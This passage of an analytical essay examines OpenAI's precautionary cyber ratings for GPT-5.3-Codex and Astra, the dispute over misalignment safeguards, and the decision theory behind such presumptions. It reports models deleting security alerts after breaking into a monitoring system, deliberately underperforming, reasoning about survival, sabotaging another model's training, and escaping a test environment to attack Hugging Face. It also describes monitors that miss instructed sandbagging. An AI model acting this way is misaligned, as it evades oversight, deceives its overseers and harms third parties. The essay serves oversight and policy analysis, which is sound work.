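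The rating also raised the question of whether a precautionary High rating requires safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The framework mentions such safeguards for cybersecurity, but OpenAI did not claim to have them in place. The question had not come up in biology, where High safeguards protect against thieves and malicious users.

### Why passing every test was not enough

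A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm in either way and found that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid detection. It used one test for each skill.

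| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag contests: breaking into a system to find a hidden code | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench: attacking real web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range: attacks across a simulated network | Whole operations | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

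OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. As with Anthropic's rule-out tests, a model that fails one is below High, but a model that passes them all may still be below it. OpenAI said the tests are easier than real attacks. The contests cover isolated skills and attack paths set up in advance. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The Cyber Range is tidier than a real network and does not yet represent a hardened target, where defenders might notice and stop an attack.

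OpenAI could rule out High capability for earlier models because each had missed at least one of three thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, but had not shown that the model had it either. This is a clearer argument for a precautionary rating than OpenAI gave for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 thinking.

The earlier findings that models were below High depend on the assumption that a High model needs all three skills. By the framework's definition, however, a model could be High because it is excellent at finding vulnerabilities, even if it cannot run a whole attack. Human attackers could supply the missing skills. If that is a realistic threat, the earlier findings are less secure.

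### The difference from earlier models

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It then also rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High, because that model lacked the necessary "operational consistency".

The published scores only partly support this distinction. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102, which is well within chance. The Cyber Range gap is larger, but a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 trials, so the score barely measures consistency. Four of the 15 scenarios were also new. On the 11 older ones, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine and GPT-5.2-Codex eight. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, so readers cannot tell which test GPT-5.2-Codex had failed.

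The way GPT-5.3-Codex solved some scenarios is better evidence of improvement. In one, it had to realise that a server was running an altered program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the necessary memory addresses. In another, the model set off too many security alerts, so it found a key in a log file, got into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. The model failed this scenario once OpenAI blocked that unintended route.

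Outside tests gave less striking results. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of the company's simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did no better at finding vulnerabilities or evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. This is fair evidence that the model was below High, though failing one company's hardest test does not rule out High capability.

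Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. Scores in one capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The statement committed OpenAI to preparing for a High model, but not to rating every new model High. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High at around the same time.

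### "Hits" High or "treated as" High

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quoted both this post and OpenAI's caveat about definitive evidence, then explained the rating to mean that OpenAI believes the model could meaningfully enable real cyber harm. Altman's wording supports that explanation, but the system card does not, because OpenAI wrote there that it "cannot be certain" the model has these capabilities.

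The framework's duties apply to models that "reach" High, so all of them applied to GPT-5.3-Codex if it met that threshold. If OpenAI was only treating the model as High, it is less clear that the company had taken on every duty.

### Which duties OpenAI carried out

OpenAI lists four duties for High capability in cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

| Duty | What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex |
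|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | Described its controls, but did not state that they met the standard |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | In place; the Safety Advisory Group found them sufficient |
| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Not required, on OpenAI's reading |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | Access for vetted defenders; a free security tool for some open-source projects |

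The misuse safeguards resembled those for biology: training, automatic monitoring, action against accounts and a trusted access programme. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the monitor and found six. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable because an attacker would also have to avoid detection and a ban.

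The safeguards also restricted legitimate users. OpenAI sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model, and people who often used the advanced functions had to verify their identity to keep them. It also delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let developers automate their use of the model at scale. Security professionals were especially likely to be affected, because testing a company's defences looks much like attacking them. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 24% of the answers the monitor flagged should have been flagged.

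### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, objected that OpenAI had skipped the third duty. It also argued that this broke SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026 and made this previously voluntary promise enforceable. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that SB 53 requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so.

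Under the framework's table, OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Inside OpenAI, such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control, and hacking skill would help it do so.

OpenAI rejected this interpretation. It had called its own wording "ambiguous" before the complaint, in a note in the card published with the model. The note said that OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause the kind of harm High covers. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

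The same row of the table gives some support for OpenAI's reading. Its risk column mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's own controls, and introduces that risk with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". It would make sense to require a safeguard only when the risk it addresses is present.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, for three reasons. The duty itself contains no condition about autonomy. Under a second table, on long-range autonomy, a model with High capability already needs a misalignment safeguards report, so on OpenAI's reading the duty in the first table would add little. Most importantly, an appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has met the duty, and suggests tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously" as evidence. OpenAI therefore has to demonstrate a lack of autonomy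 under the duty and cannot treat it as a reason the duty doesn't apply.

Others also rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. This account comes from the Midas Project itself. Gallagher adds that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

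### The evidence on autonomy

On either reading, the outcome depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act on its own for long periods. OpenAI admitted that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Some evidence in the card suggests that the model may be able to work autonomously for long periods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. This evidence does not show that the model could carry out a severe attack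 unaided, and the model's failure on Irregular's multi-stage test suggests it could not, but OpenAI is still far from having ruled out autonomy.

OpenAI also wrote that it had no evidence of a tendency towards the relevant kinds of misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deception, but also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. When told to sabotage another model's training, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on a model's lack of capability.

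OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of Codex, but only after the model had acted. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. So if the duty applied and OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, OpenAI had not met the duty.

OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability or long-range autonomy. In the same card, it assumed that the model might have the cyber capability but did not have the autonomy, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker. The framework already names autonomy tests as the way to show that these safeguards are unnecessary. This weakens one possible defence of the difference, which is that autonomy is only a "research category" in the framework, with no agreed threshold, and that a company cannot take precautions against everything it cannot measure.

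### What happened afterwards

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. According to Gallagher, SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. No ruling on the complaint had become public by early December 2026.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were now. The attack was the kind of event the disputed duty exists to prevent, and OpenAI's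 February defence was no longer plausible for its newest models. However, the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. By September, OpenAI was warning in *Path to Astra* that misaligned actions were a risk in "both internal development and external deployment".

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of SB 53, a law it had once opposed. California's Attorney General announced a formal investigation of the attack the same month. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

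California sued OpenAI on 16 November, Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The heading of the California Attorney General's Office *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is similar to the Midas Project's complaint, but it is mainly about the attack on Hugging Face.

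OpenAI promised in February to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework, but version 2, which contains the disputed wording, is still in force.

### Whether "treated as High" brings every duty

Both sides seem to have assumed that treating a model as High brings the same duties as finding that it is High. OpenAI never argued that a precautionary rating carries fewer duties. Its note covers any model "classified as High", and by OpenAI's account a model proven to be High would also have been exempt from the misalignment duty if it lacked autonomy.

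The framework does not say that a precautionary High rating brings every duty of a High rating. A company could argue that because the duties apply only to models that "reach" High, it may choose which ones to accept for models rated High as a precaution. Outsiders would then learn almost nothing from a precautionary rating and would have to check each safeguard separately. The company would also be most likely to leave out the duties it found hardest. OpenAI could base its misuse safeguards on those it had tested in biology, but it had no adequate safeguards for internal deployment.

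There is a reasonable case for treating the duties separately, since they address different risks. A malicious user can do harm if the model has High cyber capability and the misuse safeguards fail. Harm from the model's own behaviour requires more things to be true at once:

P(model can and would cause harm) = P(High) × P(autonomous, given High) × P(misaligned, given both)

If the last two probabilities are small, expensive safeguards may not be worthwhile even when the first is large. Requiring every duty could also discourage companies from making precautionary ratings at all. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, as saying that the old version created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

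These are good reasons to let a developer drop a duty when it can show that the specific risk is absent, but not when the risk is merely unproven. The precautionary argument assumes that missing proof doesn't justify weaker protection, and that applies to autonomy as much as to hacking. Under its existing framework, OpenAI could have written a Safeguards Report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, setting out the evidence and its limitations for the Safety Advisory Group. If the evidence was too weak for that report, OpenAI could have restricted the model's internal use until it had better tests or better monitoring.

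## Astra, August 2026: "cannot rule out" becomes a finding

Six months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was again unsure whether a model met a capability threshold, this time Critical rather than High. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and it called the results preliminary. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

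A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened, critical systems in real use, without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

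### What OpenAI learned in 25 days

OpenAI published no scores on 7 August. It presented its evidence in the 1 September announcement and, in more detail, in the system card two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working exploits. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

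OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship model, while producing far less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits.

The third body of evidence came from trials that OpenAI's security experts ran on widely used, hardened software. They gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and a goal, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

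Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to take control of it within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the product names.

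### Which evidence fits the threshold

| Evidence | What Astra had to do | How it bears on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws | Suggests the skill, but the model may have remembered some answers |
| Newer version of the test | Exploit recently published flaws | Suggests the skill more strongly; the unknown flaws were incidental |
| Expert trials | Find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened products | Matches most of the wording, on a small number of targets |
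| Irregular's outside tests | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | Matches on unknown flaws, but not on fully hardened targets |

The expert trials are the main support for the finding. Even a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws cannot show that a model meets the first condition, because the model did not have to discover the flaws. In the trials, Astra had to find flaws in real products and exploit them.

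OpenAI had used the same kind of test to reach the opposite result for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evaluations on two browsers, Sol found bugs and some parts of an exploit, but OpenAI reported that it did not produce a complete, working exploit by itself "under the conditions tested". Astra did produce one, which makes the difference between their ratings much easier to follow than that between o3 and GPT-5 thinking in biology, where the scores were about equal.

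OpenAI did not clearly show that every part of the threshold was met. It described successes against one browser and one operating system, which is not obviously "many" systems, and it did not explain how it had checked "all severity levels". Its public summary of the threshold left out the phrase about severity and replaced the framework's "without human intervention" with the looser "without a person guiding each step". The experts did intervene once, when they asked for the exploit to be adapted, but they gave no help with how to do it.

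The results from Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, are harder to reconcile with the finding. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published this result without explaining how it fits with its own trials. Irregular tested Astra without internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed it, and the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened".

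A strict reader could therefore argue that OpenAI had shown Critical capability on a few targets and inferred the rest. The inference is reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use, and a model that can break into both within two days can probably break into much else. The inference also went against OpenAI's interest in avoiding extra duties, though announcing the finding also advertised the model's ability.

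### Why doubt costs more at Critical

A company that is unsure whether a model is High can keep training it. At Critical, safeguards also apply during development, so a mistaken rating slows the company's own research, and the delay grows for as long as the doubt lasts.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff do not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the work.

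OpenAI also slowed Astra's release. *Axios* reported this first, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, which quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration of "plans to delay the release". *Axios* thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

Caution is no less worthwhile at Critical, despite the heavier burden, because the possible harm is also greater. The framework warns that a Critical model could lead to catastrophe if even a single actor used it against military or industrial systems, or against OpenAI's own infrastructure. Theft or misbehaviour during development could cause that harm before any customer had access. But the heavier burden gives a company a stronger reason to avoid saying that it cannot rule out Critical capability than to avoid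 saying the same about High, and a stronger reason to resolve the doubt quickly once it has said so.

### The halt in the framework and the pause in practice

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights. Work that met the requirements continued.

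Eleven days later, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. But OpenAI's September account links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the doubt about Astra.

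OpenAI can defend the partial pause by citing the wording of the text. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not say that Astra had done so until 1 September. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards, even if it has not finished building them. If the requirements of 7 August specified those safeguards, OpenAI had already met the condition for ending a halt when it made its finding.

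Section 4.4 of the framework fits OpenAI's conduct better. It requires additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical, which covers at least some cases of doubt. The general clause requires OpenAI only to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The framework therefore provides a clearer basis for precaution at Critical than at High.

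The weak point in this defence is that OpenAI never published a Critical standard. Its August and September statements list many controls but not the level of protection those controls had to achieve, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had specified enough on 7 August to continue part of the work. The framework update that OpenAI had expected to make first would have been the natural place for the standard.

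By September, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also began to monitor the public version for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first, and that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

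The 1 September finding did not lift any of these restrictions. OpenAI could release Astra because it now trusted its safeguards, and it would have needed much the same safeguards if it still could not rule out Critical capability.

### The complaint that OpenAI had reached Critical earlier

Two weeks before the first Astra statement, OpenAI faced the opposite criticism. Several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack, which had exploited previously unknown flaws, already seemed to be Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the unreleased model involved looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that, on a plain reading, the threshold would be met. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, wanted OpenAI to explain how the threshold worked if this attack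 did not cross it.

OpenAI did not answer the question about Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. OpenAI had also said it would take the results to its Safety Advisory Group under the framework. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release and whose weights it had since quarantined. It did not give that model a rating.

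Johnston also gave the best argument for OpenAI, which is that the threshold calls for exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. It is also debatable whether the systems were "hardened" or numerous enough. The incident therefore did not prove that either model was Critical.

OpenAI also had evidence against rating GPT-5.6 Sol as Critical. Sol had failed to complete an exploit in the browser evaluations, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found "clear limitations against hardened targets". Sol also played the smaller part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed Sol as High and not Critical, but did not explain how the incident had affected that judgement. It later reported that its normal production safeguards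 would probably have prevented the attack, which is relevant to whether Sol was safe to sell but not to how capable it was.

The case for a precautionary rating is much stronger for the internal research model. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical because it could not rule the capability out, and it is hard to see how it could have ruled it out for a model that had just attacked another company over several days without human direction. The framework covers important agents that a company uses only internally, so having no planned release did not justify leaving the model unrated.

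OpenAI took precautions with both, but its ratings were uneven. Immediately after the incident, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and a quarantine is stricter than anything it imposed on Astra. OpenAI had done the same with ratings in 2025, when it gave GPT-5 thinking a precautionary rating without reconsidering o3. It seems more willing to admit doubt about a model it is preparing to launch than about one it already has. Ratings matter because they commit the company to duties that outsiders can look up.

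### Why a few weeks were enough

OpenAI could settle Astra's rating quickly because its testers could watch the model do most of what the threshold describes. They could put the real software on an isolated machine, have the model attack it without human help, and see whether the exploit worked. They could do this without harming anyone, and without a comparison group or an estimate of how much the model would help a novice.

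Such a test gives a fast answer only when the model succeeds, because a working exploit shows that the model has the capability. If Astra had failed, the failure might have come from poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of capability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the deception, and the company concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

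OpenAI has no equivalent test in biology because it cannot ask novices to make a weapon. Astra's High rating in biology was still a precaution when OpenAI released the model, almost fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. By comparison, the doubt about Critical cyber capability had lasted 25 days.

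## Who has to prove what: the cases compared

OpenAI was unsure about Astra's cyber capability at first, then confirmed that it had reached the higher level. None of the other precautionary decisions has led to such a confirmation. They also differ in the reasons developers gave and in the burdens the ratings imposed. By contrast, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High.

| Model | Stated reason | Wording | Who had to prove what | Main cost of the higher rating | Outcome |
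|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Clear gains in tests | "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 | Anthropic had to show inability, under its written policy | False alarms, extra computing, vetting of scientists | Protections stayed and became permanent |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over models near the threshold | "do not have definitive evidence" | OpenAI chose to act without proof of High | Some safe biology answers blocked | Never confirmed; successors got the same rating |
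| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Reached an early-warning score | Alert threshold reached | Google DeepMind had to respond once the alert went off | Extra mitigations | No finding that it reached the critical level |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Misuse versions fell short of experts | "did not reach High capability" | OpenAI claimed inability, by a standard it did not publish | Probably the whole release | Weights released, with no way to recall them |
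| GPT-5 thinking, August 2025 | Readiness for future updates | "remains on the cusp" | OpenAI chose to act without proof of High | Small, since the safeguards were already running | Never confirmed; successors got the same rating |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (cybersecurity), February 2026 | Passed all three tests | "cannot rule out the possibility" | OpenAI assumed High cyber capability but not autonomy | Identity checks, delayed access for developers | Dispute over duties unresolved |
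| Astra (cybersecurity), August 2026 | Strong early results | "cannot rule out" Critical | OpenAI restricted work until it knew more | Delayed development and release | Critical confirmed after 25 days |

A burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence and what people assume if that side does not. Anthropic had settled both questions in advance, while OpenAI decided case by case, so it could make opposite assumptions about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability and its autonomy.

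The assumption matters most for models near a threshold, when a company most needs to know whether a model has crossed it and is most likely to lack an answer. In its report on the Opus 4 protections, Anthropic wrote that as models approach its thresholds, "it takes longer to determine their status".

### Arguments from ignorance

The precautionary decisions rest on different evidence, but most of them follow the same reasoning:

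1. Nobody has shown that the model lacks the capability.
2. There is a real chance that it has the capability.
3. If it does, releasing it with weaker safeguards could cause severe harm.
4. Stronger safeguards would prevent enough of that harm to be worth their cost.
5. So the developer should act as though the model has the capability.

On their own, steps 1 and 5 might look like an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of concluding that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it. For example, nobody has disproved that there is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, but it does not follow that there is.

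Step 5 avoids the fallacy because it concerns what to do, not what is true. People who handle guns don't believe that every gun is loaded, but they treat each one as loaded until they have checked it, because checking is easy and a mistake can kill someone. They have good reason to act as if an unchecked gun is loaded, even though the lack of a check doesn't show that it is.

The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996) that such reasoning is often legitimate when it supports a presumption, an unproven claim that people act on for the time being. A court may presume that someone missing for seven years is dead, so that the family can settle the estate. Anyone who disagrees then has to produce evidence, and the presumption ends if the missing person turns up.

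A precautionary designation is a presumption, and the direction of a presumption often depends on which mistake is worse. Criminal courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. For a model near the High threshold in biology, the worse mistake is to treat it as harmless when it is not, so the presumption should be that it is High.

Step 2 is essential, because step 1 alone is true of almost any untested program. OpenAI supported step 2 well for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had passed every test that earlier models failed, and less well for ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 thinking is an exception, because OpenAI's main reason for treating it as High was a chance that future models would be High.

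Inability claims are also arguments from ignorance. The developer reasons that the tests would have revealed the capability if the model had it, and they did not. Walton accepted arguments of this form when the search was thorough. For example, if a name is missing from a complete passenger list, that person was not on the plane. But a developer's tests are rarely that complete, because more elicitation might always reveal more capability.

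In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers for presenting a system as safe because they "cannot find issues" with it just before release. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but they mainly argue that a plane is safe because of how they designed and built it.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas engineers specify in advance what an aircraft should do. Developers may therefore have little design evidence that a model lacks a capability.

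Developers can still produce some evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss-120b to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. This is a reason to expect the model to be weak in that area, and it does not depend on the model failing a test. But the evidence is modest, because an attacker can train the model on the missing material or connect it to the web.

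### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in environmental and health policy is the idea of acting against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

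The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the mild version of the precautionary principle but attacked the stronger ones in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against anything that might cause serious harm would also forbid many precautions. Sunstein thought that strong versions seem to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

This warning applies to AI developers, whose precautions can also cause harm. A model that refuses to discuss a virus might slow work on a vaccine. A company that withholds a powerful hacking model might leave software makers unaware of flaws that attackers later find by other means. The possibility that a release might cause harm is therefore not enough to justify a High rating.

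The philosopher Daniel Steel answered this criticism in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring a precaution to be proportionate. It has to be consistent, meaning that the standard of evidence that justifies it must not also count against it. It should also be efficient, meaning that people choose the consistent precaution that costs least.

The biology safeguards probably pass the consistency test. Refusing to help a researcher could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, but only if the researcher had no other source and the delay mattered greatly. The cybersecurity safeguards are a closer case, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. OpenAI's access programmes for vetted defenders are therefore part of the justification for restricting everyone else.

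Narrow safeguards, such as blocking detailed instructions, are more efficient than withholding a whole model. OpenAI did not fully achieve this efficiency with Astra. In its September announcement, it expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend". The extra friction is defensible at launch, when a company has little experience of how people will use a model, but becomes harder to defend as the company learns more.

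### A decision rule

The simple rule applied to gpt-oss-120b, that caution is worthwhile when q > c / H, assumes that precautions prevent all the harm. Safeguards usually prevent only part of it, so a fuller rule has to allow for that. Let *p* now be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and *L* the expected harm if it has and the developer releases it without the stronger safeguards. Let *s* be the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. Without the safeguards, the expected loss is

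pL

With them, the developer pays *C*, and some of the harm remains:

p(1 − s)L + C

The safeguards are worthwhile if they reduce the expected loss:

p(1 − s)L + C < pL

Subtracting the remaining harm from both sides gives C < psL, so the developer should treat the model as High when

p > C / (sL)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safeguards cost 1 unit, the expected harm from a High model without them is 100 units, and the safeguards would prevent half of that harm. The cutoff is then 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%.

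| Probability that the model is High | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 50% | 50 | 26 |

A developer needs far more than a 2% chance that a model has crossed the threshold before it can report that it has. If the developer requires 95% confidence to report this, then at any probability between 2% and 95% it should apply the safeguards and also say that it has not shown the model to be High.

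The width of the band also explains why the developers' wording is so uninformative. In this example, a company could truthfully say that it lacks definitive evidence whenever the probability is below 95%, and that it cannot rule the capability out whenever the probability is above 2%. A model with a 3% chance of being High would get the same rating and caveats as one with a 90% chance.

The burden of proof depends on the costs. A developer that wants to omit the safeguards has to be at least 98% sure that the model is below High, while someone who wants to keep them only has to show a more than 2% chance that it isn't. If the safeguards cost ten times as much, the cutoff rises from 2% to 20% and the burden becomes more even.

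The same calculation can give different answers for open-weight and hosted models. For an open-weight model, the effective precaution is to withhold the weights, which prevents all the harm from the release but also gives up all its benefits. If those benefits are worth 20 units and *L* is still 100, the cutoff is 20%.

With these numbers, a developer that estimates a 10% chance of High capability should add safeguards to a hosted model but could release an open one. *L* might be higher for the open model because the developer cannot intervene after release. If it were 400, the cutoff would fall to 5%, and the developer should keep the weights private.

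Nobody knows *p* or *L* precisely, and the developers' published reasons for these decisions do not include estimates of them. But a developer does not need exact values. In the hosted example, if estimates of *L* range from 10 to 1,000, the cutoff lies between 20% and 0.2%. A developer who puts *p* at 30% should therefore apply the safeguards whichever estimate is right. If *p* is 3%, the choice depends on the estimate of *L*.

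The rule sets a higher cutoff when safeguards are worse. If they prevent only 5% of the harm, the cutoff rises from 2% to 20%. This gives a company with poor safeguards less reason to be cautious, but only if it must choose between releasing with those safeguards and releasing without them. It can also delay the release until it has better ones, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### How hard an inability claim is to support

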